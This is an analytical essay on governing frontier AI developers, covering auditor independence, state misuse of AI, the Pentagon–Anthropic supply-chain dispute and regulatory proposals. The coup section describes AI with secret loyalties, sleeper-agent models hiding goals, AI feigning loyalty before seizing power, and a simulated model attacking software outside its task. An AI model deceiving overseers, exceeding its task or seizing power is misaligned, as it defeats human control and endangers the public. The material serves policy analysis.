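Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture looks uncomfortably like the old system in Gujarat. Accenture won't necessarily lie, since it is a large firm with a reputation to protect and Anthropic may want to hear bad news. But Gujarat's auditors were also professionals, so Accenture's professional standing doesn't guarantee honest reports.

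### When there are only a few evaluators

The researchers introduced most of these changes together, so their experiment can't show how much each one helped. Some would be much easier than others to copy in AI.

Central payment is the easiest, because a levy on developers' revenue could fund it.

Random assignment needs a large supply of interchangeable auditors, which doesn't exist in AI. METR has put six of its 35 or so employees into one company. Teams of that size for all six companies that signed the White House's AI accord in September would require 36 people, roughly METR's entire staff. Money alone won't fix this quickly. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite successful fundraising. With only three or four qualified organisations, a developer would soon be assigned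 the same evaluator again, and each evaluator would learn the secrets of several competitors.

Rechecks can partly make up for the lack of random assignment. Suppose that an honest but unfavourable report lowers an evaluator's chance of keeping a client by p, and that the client is worth V to it. A recheck exposes a false report with probability q, and exposure costs the evaluator L in lost business and penalties. An evaluator that cares only about money has no reason to lie as long as

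qL ≥ pV.

If a client is worth £5 million and an unfavourable report lowers the chance of keeping it by 40 percentage points, honesty costs the evaluator £2 million on average. If exposure would cost £10 million, the chance of exposure must be at least 20% to keep the evaluator honest. Under random assignment, an unfavourable report barely affects the chance of keeping the client, so even rare rechecks would work. A field with too few evaluators for random assignment therefore has to recheck more often or punish false reports more heavily. The same reasoning applies to an evaluator that takes no fees, because it can still lose access it values.

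Some AI tests are easy to recheck. If an evaluator reports that a model attacked the wrong target in 29% of runs, a team from Britain's AI Security Institute could run the same test on the same version of the model. Even a small government institute could repeat a random sample of such tests, provided the developer kept the old version available. A second team would find it much harder to recheck a judgement that managers take safety warnings seriously, because two honest evaluators might interview the same people and disagree.

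### What a law could settle

Anthropic can withdraw everything it has granted METR, but a developer can't cancel a legal duty. Illinois' SB 315 requires annual audits of large developers, so a developer may be able to dismiss an auditor it dislikes but will still have to be audited. Amodei now wants legislation to cover embedded evaluators as well as audits, which would also make it harder for a company to end outside access altogether.

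But requiring audits isn't enough. Factories in Gujarat had to be audited, and their auditors still passed most of those that broke the pollution limit. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, as companies usually do for their accounts, an auditor who reports problems in an annual audit risks losing the next year's contract.

Two California bills from 2025 addressed the auditors themselves. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and withdraw approval from any that lost their independence from the industry. Certification would have been voluntary, but certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. A developer could still have chosen and paid the most lenient approved body. The legal defence would have made a lenient certificate more valuable, so the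 attorney general would have needed to watch the certifiers closely.

AB 1405 would have made AI auditors register with the state and given the public a way to report misconduct. This could have made lying riskier for auditors and exposed conflicts of interest. But registration wouldn't have changed who hires the auditor, and it wouldn't by itself have required any developer to have an audit.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary. A company that promises to work with an independent auditor can still choose the auditor and can later end the arrangement without breaking the law. The promise is most useful when it comes from a company that had not already made one, because the public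 can then hold the company to it.

All of these designs also need to specify clearly what the auditor should check. thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game if they wanted to. He adds that Anthropic has one safety framework written for California's SB 53 and another that it treats as its real policy. An auditor could truthfully confirm that a company with two such frameworks had followed the first, even if its executives made decisions under the second.

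Legislators could combine the best parts of these systems without waiting for a large auditing profession to develop. A public body could choose each developer's evaluator from a short list, pay the evaluator from a levy, and appoint it for a fixed term that the developer couldn't cut short. The evaluator could report in full to that body and publish a version without trade secrets, so that disputes about redactions wouldn't keep the facts from the government. Each member of the team could disclose shares, former employers and close relationships, and not evaluate companies where these created a conflict. Excluding everyone who has a friend at any frontier developer would probably leave no one to do the evaluations, because the field is so small.

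## How state use of powerful AI could be dangerous

If a public body chose each developer's evaluator and received the full reports, officials would learn much more about frontier AI. Some of them might also learn how to use it against the public. State misuse is the use of powerful AI by officials to escape legal limits, repress people or keep power. Rulers did all of these things long before AI, so the argument that AI makes them more dangerous has to explain what AI changes. It has five premises:

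1. Rulers have needed many people's cooperation.
2. Those people can refuse, which limits what a ruler can do.
3. AI could do their work without refusing.
4. A small group could control access to that AI.
5. Laws that restrain the group would then lose the people who enforce them.

### When soldiers and officials refuse

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. A commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag lawmakers out of the building. Many soldiers held back, and within hours 190 lawmakers got inside and voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited the vote partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

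Suppose an illegal order needs ten commanders, each of whom is 90% likely to obey. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If machines that always obey replace eight of them, the chance rises to 81%. Real commanders watch one another, so the rest may refuse if they see a few others refuse early on, or obey if the order seems to be succeeding.

Replacing soldiers and police with machines could remove a check on state abuse, even if their refusal to follow orders only sometimes prevents it. That check matters most in countries where other protections are already failing. Refusal often fails, as it did in 1989 when Xu Qinxian, a Chinese general, refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The army court-martialled him, and other units went in and killed hundreds of people, perhaps many more. Disobedience can also cause harm, since soldiers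 sometimes stage coups and police officers sometimes ignore lawful orders to stop beating people. A machine that reliably followed the law would be an improvement on some armies.

Cooperation is also expensive. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, and even more informers, in a country of some 16 million people. At $40,000 a year each, the employees alone would cost about $3.6 billion. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Britain's Zero Energy test cost roughly $2.30 per million tokens. If each of 16 million people sent and received 7,000 tokens of text a day, a model could read all of it at that price for about $94 million a year, or $6 per person. This excludes the cost of collecting the messages and of the police who would act on them, but a government could afford to read far more than the Stasi did.

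### AI that answers to one person

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways advanced AI could free a leader from depending on other people.

Singular loyalty means an AI workforce obeys one person or a small group. This could happen without anyone plotting it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, military officials buy robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival country. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The designers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't make clear which comes first, so some robots will carry out an illegal order.

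An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve everybody but covertly serves one person. The head of a developer could tell the company's AI engineers to build this loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to later generations and eventually to military systems. Researchers have built small demonstrations of "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they get a chance to act on it. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI companies are the most likely source of secret loyalties, ahead of government officials and foreign spies.

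A few people with exclusive access to powerful AI would have abilities that nobody else has, in areas such as hacking, weapons design or political strategy. They might not need to control a whole army to seize power, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other forces did not intervene.

A sensible person plotting a coup with AI would worry that the AI might disobey. In a simulation run by Britain's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra attacked software outside its task in 29% of runs. Forethought replies that someone might still attempt a coup with AI that only pretended to be loyal. The coup could succeed for a while, until the AI took power for itself. That possibility would not reassure the public, though it might deter a plotter who had considered it.

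Unreliability is also less of an obstacle to repression than to most other uses of AI. A hospital can't use a system that gives one patient in ten the wrong drug, but a secret police force that wants to frighten people may not mind if one arrest in ten is a mistake.

The more serious problem is that AI can't yet do much of the work. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that all three risks depended on AI far more advanced than anything then available. Models have improved a great deal since, especially at hacking, but no army can replace its infantry with them. AI is much closer to replacing analysts who read intercepted messages than officers who make arrests, so a government will probably be able to watch people with little human help well before it can arrest them that way.

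Even when AI systems can do people's work, it will matter who supplies them. Ten copies of one model don't decide independently the way ten commanders might, so if there is a 90% chance that the model obeys an illegal order, there is a 90% chance that all ten copies do. Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from several providers. If a coup needed three separately built systems, each 90% likely to obey and deciding independently, the chance that all three obeyed would be 73%.

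### Rivals, courts and defenders

Several companies now have frontier models, and open-weight models follow within months, so a government would struggle to keep powerful AI to itself. Journalists, opposition parties and courts can also use AI to find security flaws in their own computers, expose forged videos or search thousands of official documents for signs of a crime.

These defences would help, but they have limits. A lead of a few months may be enough time to break into an opponent's network before an election. Developers also keep their strongest models internal for months, and Forethought expects the leader's advantage to grow once AI can do most AI research. And a newspaper with the same model as the interior ministry still can't tap phones or arrest anyone. The premise that a few people could control access is weak while several developers compete and publish, but would be much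 stronger if one project pulled far ahead or a government took over the leading one.

A judge can rule a surveillance programme illegal only if somebody tells the court about it, and somebody then has to switch the programme off. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for America's National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. Two years later a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised this. If AI had done the work of Snowden and his colleagues, there might have been nobody to reveal the programme.

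AI could also make officials easier to check. An AI system can record every instruction it receives, and inspectors can test a copy of it in ways they can't test a human officer. Designers could train it to refuse illegal orders or report them. But whoever controls the system may be able to delete the records and retrain the model. Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. It is more hopeful about safeguards that no single person can remove, such as technically enforced terms of service.

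### Governments that need their citizens less

Citizens could also lose influence without anyone seizing power. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that governments, markets and cultures serve people partly because they need people to keep them going. Governments need workers to pay taxes, soldiers to fight and officials to run public services. If AI gradually takes over this work, governments will have less reason to listen to citizens, even if nobody intends that result.

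Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages and spending. A general strike that halves those taxes costs the government 40% of its revenue. If AI companies later provide most of the revenue, and taxes on wages and spending provide only 20%, the same strike costs the government 10%, and it could wait for the strikers to give up.

Some oil-rich states already work like this. They can pay for police and public services without taxing their citizens much. Many of them are dictatorships, though scholars disagree about how far oil is to blame. Norway was already a democracy when it found its large oil reserves, and it remains one. Its case fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument only loosely, and it suggests that countries with strong institutions could keep them after AI arrives.

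Pensioners are another counterexample. Most don't work, and in many countries they have great political influence because they vote. But workers expect to retire one day, so they have an interest in treating pensioners well. If most people stopped being economically useful, they would have to rely on votes and laws alone. That might be enough, but no country has tried it.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that these changes would reinforce one another. Companies that made money without employing people could spend some of it lobbying politicians for laws that helped them employ even fewer. The argument is hard to test because it describes an economy that doesn't exist yet and may take decades to arrive. If it is right, rules about what officials may do with AI would help little, because the harm could happen without any official doing anything wrong.

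### Surveillance and policing systems in six countries

Governments already use simpler AI to watch and judge people. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six systems from countries with very different governments.

| System | Country | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Record number plates that police can search |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Compare passers-by with a police watchlist |
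| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | Scored welfare applications in Amsterdam for investigation |
| Lavender | Israel | Reportedly marked people in Gaza as suspected militants |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China | Combines data on people in Xinjiang and flags some to police |
| Sfera | Russia | Recognises faces in the Moscow metro |

Sania and colleagues followed each system through ten stages or aspects of its life, including the original idea, the supplier contract, testing, oversight and what has happened since launch. They drew on academic work, investigative journalism, audits and official documents. They then looked for features that helped officials do things typical of authoritarian governments, such as weakening accountability or intimidating people before they protest.

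These features appeared in both democracies and autocracies, in different combinations, although the researchers had expected them to differ a lot between the two. Governments took data collected for administration and used it for policing or political punishment. Laws had gaps and so failed to deter misuse. Some systems recorded traits that identified members of vulnerable groups. People who were supposed to check the systems' results often failed to do so.

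In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted intelligence officers who said they had spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by Lavender, an Israeli military system, before approving a bombing, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers' account is accurate, people still made the decisions but hardly checked the system's results, which suggests that AI can make people less likely to refuse a strike even when it doesn't replace them.

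The study also found that a system can be dangerous without being centralised. A single system run by a security ministry may escape formal oversight because the ministry answers only to the executive. When a company owns the cameras and hundreds of police forces search the data, the company and each force can say somebody else is responsible. In 2025, for example, American journalists found that local police had searched Flock's network on behalf of federal immigration agents, who had no contract with the company.

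The six cases studied by Sania and colleagues are useful evidence of how officials come to misuse AI, but not of how often they do. Sania and colleagues chose systems that already fitted their categories of surveillance, predictive policing and information control and had enough public documentation in English. They acknowledge gaps in what is known about such secretive systems. The six cases can't show whether a democracy that buys facial recognition becomes less democratic.

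The comparison also covers very different levels of harm. Amsterdam tested SlimmeCheck for bias, found some, and abandoned it after a trial. That looks more like a democracy correcting a mistake than authoritarianism, and it has little in common with choosing whom to bomb. None of the six systems is a frontier model. They support the claim that officials will use AI to bypass human checks when the law allows it, but provide little evidence about whether AI could replace an army.

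### The danger of a weak state

If governments avoided powerful AI altogether because of these dangers, criminals, hostile states and company executives would still have it. A government without frontier AI would struggle to find flaws in its hospitals' software before attackers did, or to tell whether a developer's claims about a new model were true.

A government that doesn't understand frontier AI would also be worse at stopping a coup by a company. Forethought ranks the leaders of AI companies alongside heads of state and generals as the people most likely to seize power with AI. An official who has never examined a frontier model is unlikely to notice that it is secretly loyal to the head of the company that built it. Forethought therefore wants governments to oversee developers more closely and to build technical skill in both the executive and the legislature. Skill in the legislature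 seems especially valuable, because a parliamentary committee can understand a model but commands no troops that it could equip with one.

### The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the clearest recent case of a supplier refusing a government some of what it wants from AI. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

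American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. It had already cleared the company for secret work after 18 months of vetting. The terms for military users allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

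That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on surveillance and on killing people without human control. Amodei argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill people without human control. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

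On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The Act lets the government direct private industry for national defence. The two threats were inconsistent, because the first implied that Anthropic was too dangerous to use and the second that the government could not do without it.

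Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even for work unrelated to defence. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, from 2010 and 2018.

### Two laws and two rulings

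Anthropic sued in California over the 2010 law and in Washington over the 2018 law. The 2010 law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, or otherwise subvert it. Congress passed the law because it was worried about attacks through a global supply chain.

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the company didn't meet the legal definition and that Hegseth had skipped required steps. The government's reasons came from a four-page memo by under secretary Emil Michael, dated three days after the public announcements. Michael warned that Anthropic might have a hidden way to disable or alter Claude during a war. But the government didn't rebut Anthropic's evidence that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and eventually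 conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

The government's remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic, partly because the company had criticised it in the press. Lin concluded that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She doubted that officials really feared sabotage. The day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. By April the government was discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos.

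In the Washington case, by contrast, the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

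On 25 September, the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to do certain things, whatever its motives. myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions" and did not dispute Lin's conclusions about the other law.

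Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and thought it covered only deliberate subversion or deception. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

Her reading seems better to me as a matter of policy, though a court has to interpret the law Congress wrote.

 

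National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that the majority's reading is so broad that the government could apply it to any software company that can cut off a customer for not paying, or that sends out updates. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling even though Congress's own words described a different kind of threat.

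The two courts also disagreed about free speech, and the difference between the laws doesn't explain why. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints a passage in which Katsas relied on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon gave it a contract anyway. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term. Henderson didn't address the free speech question, because she thought the 2018 law didn't authorise the designation.

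Katsas's timeline is good evidence that Hegseth would not have acted if Anthropic had signed, but weaker evidence about why the punishment was so severe. A department that only wanted a different contract could have accepted Amodei's offer and changed suppliers. Michael's memo also listed Anthropic's hostility "through the press" among the reasons the risk had risen. The rulings are easier to reconcile given that the judges were reviewing different actions. Katsas was considering the Pentagon's removal of Claude from its own supply chain, while Lin was also considering Trump's ban across the government and Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic. A disagreement over one contract can hardly explain those broader bans.

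On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question broad enough to need the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work and the work contractors do for it, but the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

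### A check on the state or a private veto

Anthropic's supporters can say that it acted as a conscientious officer would when it was asked to help with anything the law allowed and declined two uses that could be turned against citizens or kill people by mistake. A promise to stay within the law protects people only as far as the law does. For example, American agencies can buy Americans' location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI makes it much easier to turn that data into a record of where millions of people go and whom they meet. The main American limits on autonomous weapons have been in a Pentagon directive, which a defense secretary can rewrite without asking Congress.

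The Pentagon's supporters answer that nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits, which nobody defending a ship against missiles would want to do.

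The Pentagon also had a legitimate worry about what it was buying. At the May hearing, Katsas said the model might not work as the government wanted, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. This resembles Forethought's fear of secret loyalties. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude before using it, but tests might miss a model that hides its behaviour until a particular moment. However, that is a reason to inspect every supplier's models, because banning only Anthropic does not address a hidden loyalty in a model from a company that agreed to whatever the Pentagon asked.

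Anthropic also had less power than the word "veto" implies. The company couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and it had no technical means of enforcing its contract. If an officer had used Claude for a prohibited kind of surveillance, Anthropic would probably have found out only if somebody told the company. Claude's training might have made it refuse some requests, but Anthropic relied mostly on the Pentagon's own lawyers and officers to follow the contract.

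Both sides have a point because they are answering different questions. A company should be free to refuse to sell a product for a purpose it considers dangerous, and the government should be free to buy from another supplier. What surveillance of Americans the law should permit is a separate question, and Congress should decide it. A contract is a poor substitute for a law, since Anthropic could change its terms next year without consulting voters. But when Congress hasn't acted, a supplier's refusal may still be better than no limit. The government's position is much harder to defend when it goes beyond changing suppliers and tries to cut the company off from customers unconnected to the military.

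### What a government can do to a developer

The dispute shows how many ways a government can pressure a developer. Within a week the administration had moved to end Anthropic's federal business, ordered contractors to avoid the company and threatened to use the law to take its product. Trump also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic didn't help during the changeover. Lin suspended the designation under the 2010 law within a month, and in August she found much of the administration's conduct illegal. But the designation under the 2018 law stayed in force throughout, and a company that couldn't survive without military customers until the courts ruled would have had to give in.

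Anthropic could survive the ban. It told the court in Washington that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but its valuation reportedly rose to more than $900 billion after the ban. The $200 million agreement was about 0.02% of that. For a developer worth $1 billion, the same contract would equal 20% of its value, and its executives would find it much harder to refuse the government. The government also needed Anthropic's technology. News reports in April said that the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos, less than two months after Trump told every agency to stop using the company's products.

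None of this shows that the government misused AI. Neither court found that the Pentagon had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control, or that it planned to. The Pentagon asked for lawful uses, and a customer may want fewer restrictions simply to avoid arguing with a supplier in an emergency. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable. But the lack of evidence is only slightly reassuring, because much of the work is secret and Anthropic can't see it.

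The case also shows a weakness in relying on several suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Suppose each of three suppliers has an independent 50% chance of refusing to help with some abuse. A government that needs all three has a 12.5% chance of getting the help it wants, while one that needs only one of them has an 87.5% chance. Buying from several suppliers therefore protects the public if an abuse requires all of their systems, but it makes things worse if a leader can choose the supplier most willing to help.

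People inside the companies can still object. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, a competitor of their employers. In 2018, protests by Google's staff helped persuade the company not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. But a developer depends less on its staff as AI takes over their work, so an executive who wanted to accept a government's terms might one day have far fewer engineers to persuade. Claude already does most of the work on about a quarter of Anthropic's research tasks.

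## How much power should come with knowledge?

A ministry that only receives reports can't stop a dangerous release, but one that owns a frontier model can use it against the public. Governments can hold five degrees of power over frontier AI: to be informed, to inspect, to stop a release or a training run, to direct what a company develops, and to own the company or its models. Most real proposals combine two or three of these powers.

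| Power | What officials learn | Why companies would want to capture it | How officials could abuse it | Proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To be informed | What the company has to report | Vague reports cost less than frank ones | Bury an unfriendly company in demands | Transparency duties on large developers |
| To inspect | Whether the reports are true | A lenient inspector makes a certificate cheap | Pass on what inspectors find to hackers and spies | Certified private oversight |
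| To stop | Slightly more, since silence now delays a release | One decision can be worth over $1 billion | Trade approval for favours | Amodei's five principles; the "DMV for AI"; Sanders's agency |
| To direct | The company's plans and how it uses its computing power | Contracts, subsidies and legal protection | Order tools for repression | State direction of private companies |
| To own | Whatever the project's managers pass on | The managers become the state's only experts | Use the models when no outsider can refuse | A single national project |

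Officials gain most of their understanding from reports and inspections. Directing or owning AI developers adds less to that understanding but greatly increases what officials could do with the models.

### Being informed

Legislators who write a transparency law have to decide which developers to cover. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes basing this on the company instead of the model, for example by covering any company that spends more than a set amount a year on AI research. Its best example is o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. It beat many frontier models at maths and coding, but California's SB 1047, which relied on training computation, would almost certainly not have covered it.

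A rule for whole companies can also deal with problems that a test of one model won't reveal, such as an employee who could sabotage the safety systems. But it would miss a small company that had stolen a strong model. Anthropic's June 2026 framework set thresholds for both models and companies. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the framework would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

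Ball and Ramakrishnan don't say what companies should have to disclose. Ball later drafted his own bill, described in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. It would require developers that spend enough on research to disclose how they evaluate and reduce frontier risks, and developers of widely used language models to publish how they intend the models to behave. It would also bar states from passing certain kinds of AI law for three years. Developers would gain most from this ban, because they could publish a vague safety plan and still escape stricter state rules.

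### Inspecting

Ball's other proposal, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, relies on private inspectors, much as California's SB 813 would have. Several authorised bodies would compete to certify developers that chose to join, and nobody could sue a certified developer for harm its customers caused by misusing its models.

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a compulsory version. The government would decide what results it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them, and each developer would have to choose one and buy its services.

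The FRONTIER Act would bring licensed verifiers into federal law. According to Fathom (2026), the bill sets one public standard, "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", and lets the government revoke a verifier's licence if its work proves inadequate in practice. Fathom is a non-profit that championed licensed verifiers, and Ball was a fellow there.

Verifiers that compete for customers have a reason to be lenient, as Gujarat's auditors did, and catastrophes are too rare to expose them. If a lax verifier lets through a 1% chance of disaster each year, it has about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of still having a clean record after ten years. Officials would therefore have to revoke licences based on rechecks and near misses.

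Private inspection reduces the danger of state misuse because officials can receive findings without a copy of the model. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls. But an official who can revoke a private inspector's licence can also pressure that inspector.

### Stopping

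The American government has already stopped access to frontier models, although Congress hasn't set up a system for doing so. On 12 June 2026 the commerce secretary's office directed Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everybody. The company says it had about 90 minutes' warning and no specifics, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026).

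Earlier that month, Trump had signed an order that set up a classified, voluntary testing programme. Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that this had become a licensing system in practice, and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a licence. (The post carries a disclaimer that it does not give OpenAI's views.) Critics of a legal power to block models should compare that power with this system, since the government may still interfere with companies if Congress does nothing.

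Amodei's five principles of November 2026 would put the power into law, for frontier companies only. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the fullest summary:

- Companies would assess a new model's risks when they start to train it or use it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed private testers would test for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
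- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
- A qualified agency, such as CAISSI, would set levels of capability that a model couldn't pass unless its safety had improved to match.

Amodei doesn't say what those levels should be, and CAISSI would need far more than its $10 million a year to set them. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that regulators would have to follow clear procedures before blocking anything.

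The waiting period has the most effect when AI is improving fastest. Suppose a developer could build a new model every 60 days, or about six a year, if it could use each model immediately to help build the next. A 90-day wait would lengthen each cycle to 150 days and cut the rate to about 2.4 a year. If each model took 300 days to build anyway, the wait would reduce the rate only from 1.2 a year to 0.9. The real slowdown would be smaller, because the developer could keep using older models during the wait.

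Common Dreams reports that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, thinks the proposed waits are too short and would let the industry "get dangerously close to the line". Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to judging models one at a time. They argue that nobody can reliably predict a model's dangers, so companies would carry on with "a stamp of approval". This is a strong objection to relying on tests to catch dangers that nobody has thought of, but a weaker one to testing for a specific ability, such as breaking into a network, which Britain's AI Security Institute has measured well enough to justify some decisions.

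Companies also have much more to gain from influencing officials who can block models. If a new model would earn $20 million a day, a 60-day block would cost its developer $1.2 billion. If favours are worth half as much to an official as they cost the company, Dal Bó's formula implies that keeping the official honest would take a reward of $600 million. No government will pay that, so people other than the official need to see the evidence.

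The power to block a model may also make companies less frank. A developer has a much stronger reason to understate a risk if the result could be a $1.2 billion block rather than an embarrassing report. In Crawford and Sobel's model, raising the company's bias from 0.05 to 0.2 makes the regulator's error nearly four times as large. A company that needs permission can't just stay silent, but it can still understate the risk, so a government with the power to stop a model also needs the power to inspect it.

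### The "DMV for AI"

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American brokers under government oversight. AI companies would fund it, but independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats. At first, companies would voluntarily send it frontier models up to 30 days before release. Once its tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

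Sacks calls this a "DMV for AI". According to Freedom Bunker, he considers it a government agency in disguise and the word "self-regulating" a "total fig leaf". The Tech Trenches newsletter article *The AI Regulator Funded by the Labs It Inspects* raises the opposite concern, that the body would serve the companies that paid for it and helped design its tests. The article cites Andrew Tuch, a law professor who read FINRA's disciplinary cases from 2008 to 2013 and found that FINRA had sanctioned only eighteen investment bankers, none for advising on a public merger or a registered offering.

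Both could be right, since a body could let companies write the tests and still give the White House a way to delay a company it disliked. A levy fixed by law would solve the funding problem, since companies couldn't cut it after a strict decision. The tests are a harder problem. Hassabis wants the body to develop its own secret tests "eventually", but a law would need to set a date.

Sacks also predicts that approvals would take years, as he says they do for new drugs and aircraft. Congress could set a 30-day limit, after which a company could release its model if the body had not decided. This would prevent long waits, but a dangerous model might be released because the testers were busy.

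### Sanders's agency

Sanders and Casar go further than Amodei or Hassabis. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the bans could face 20 years in prison. After the pause, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

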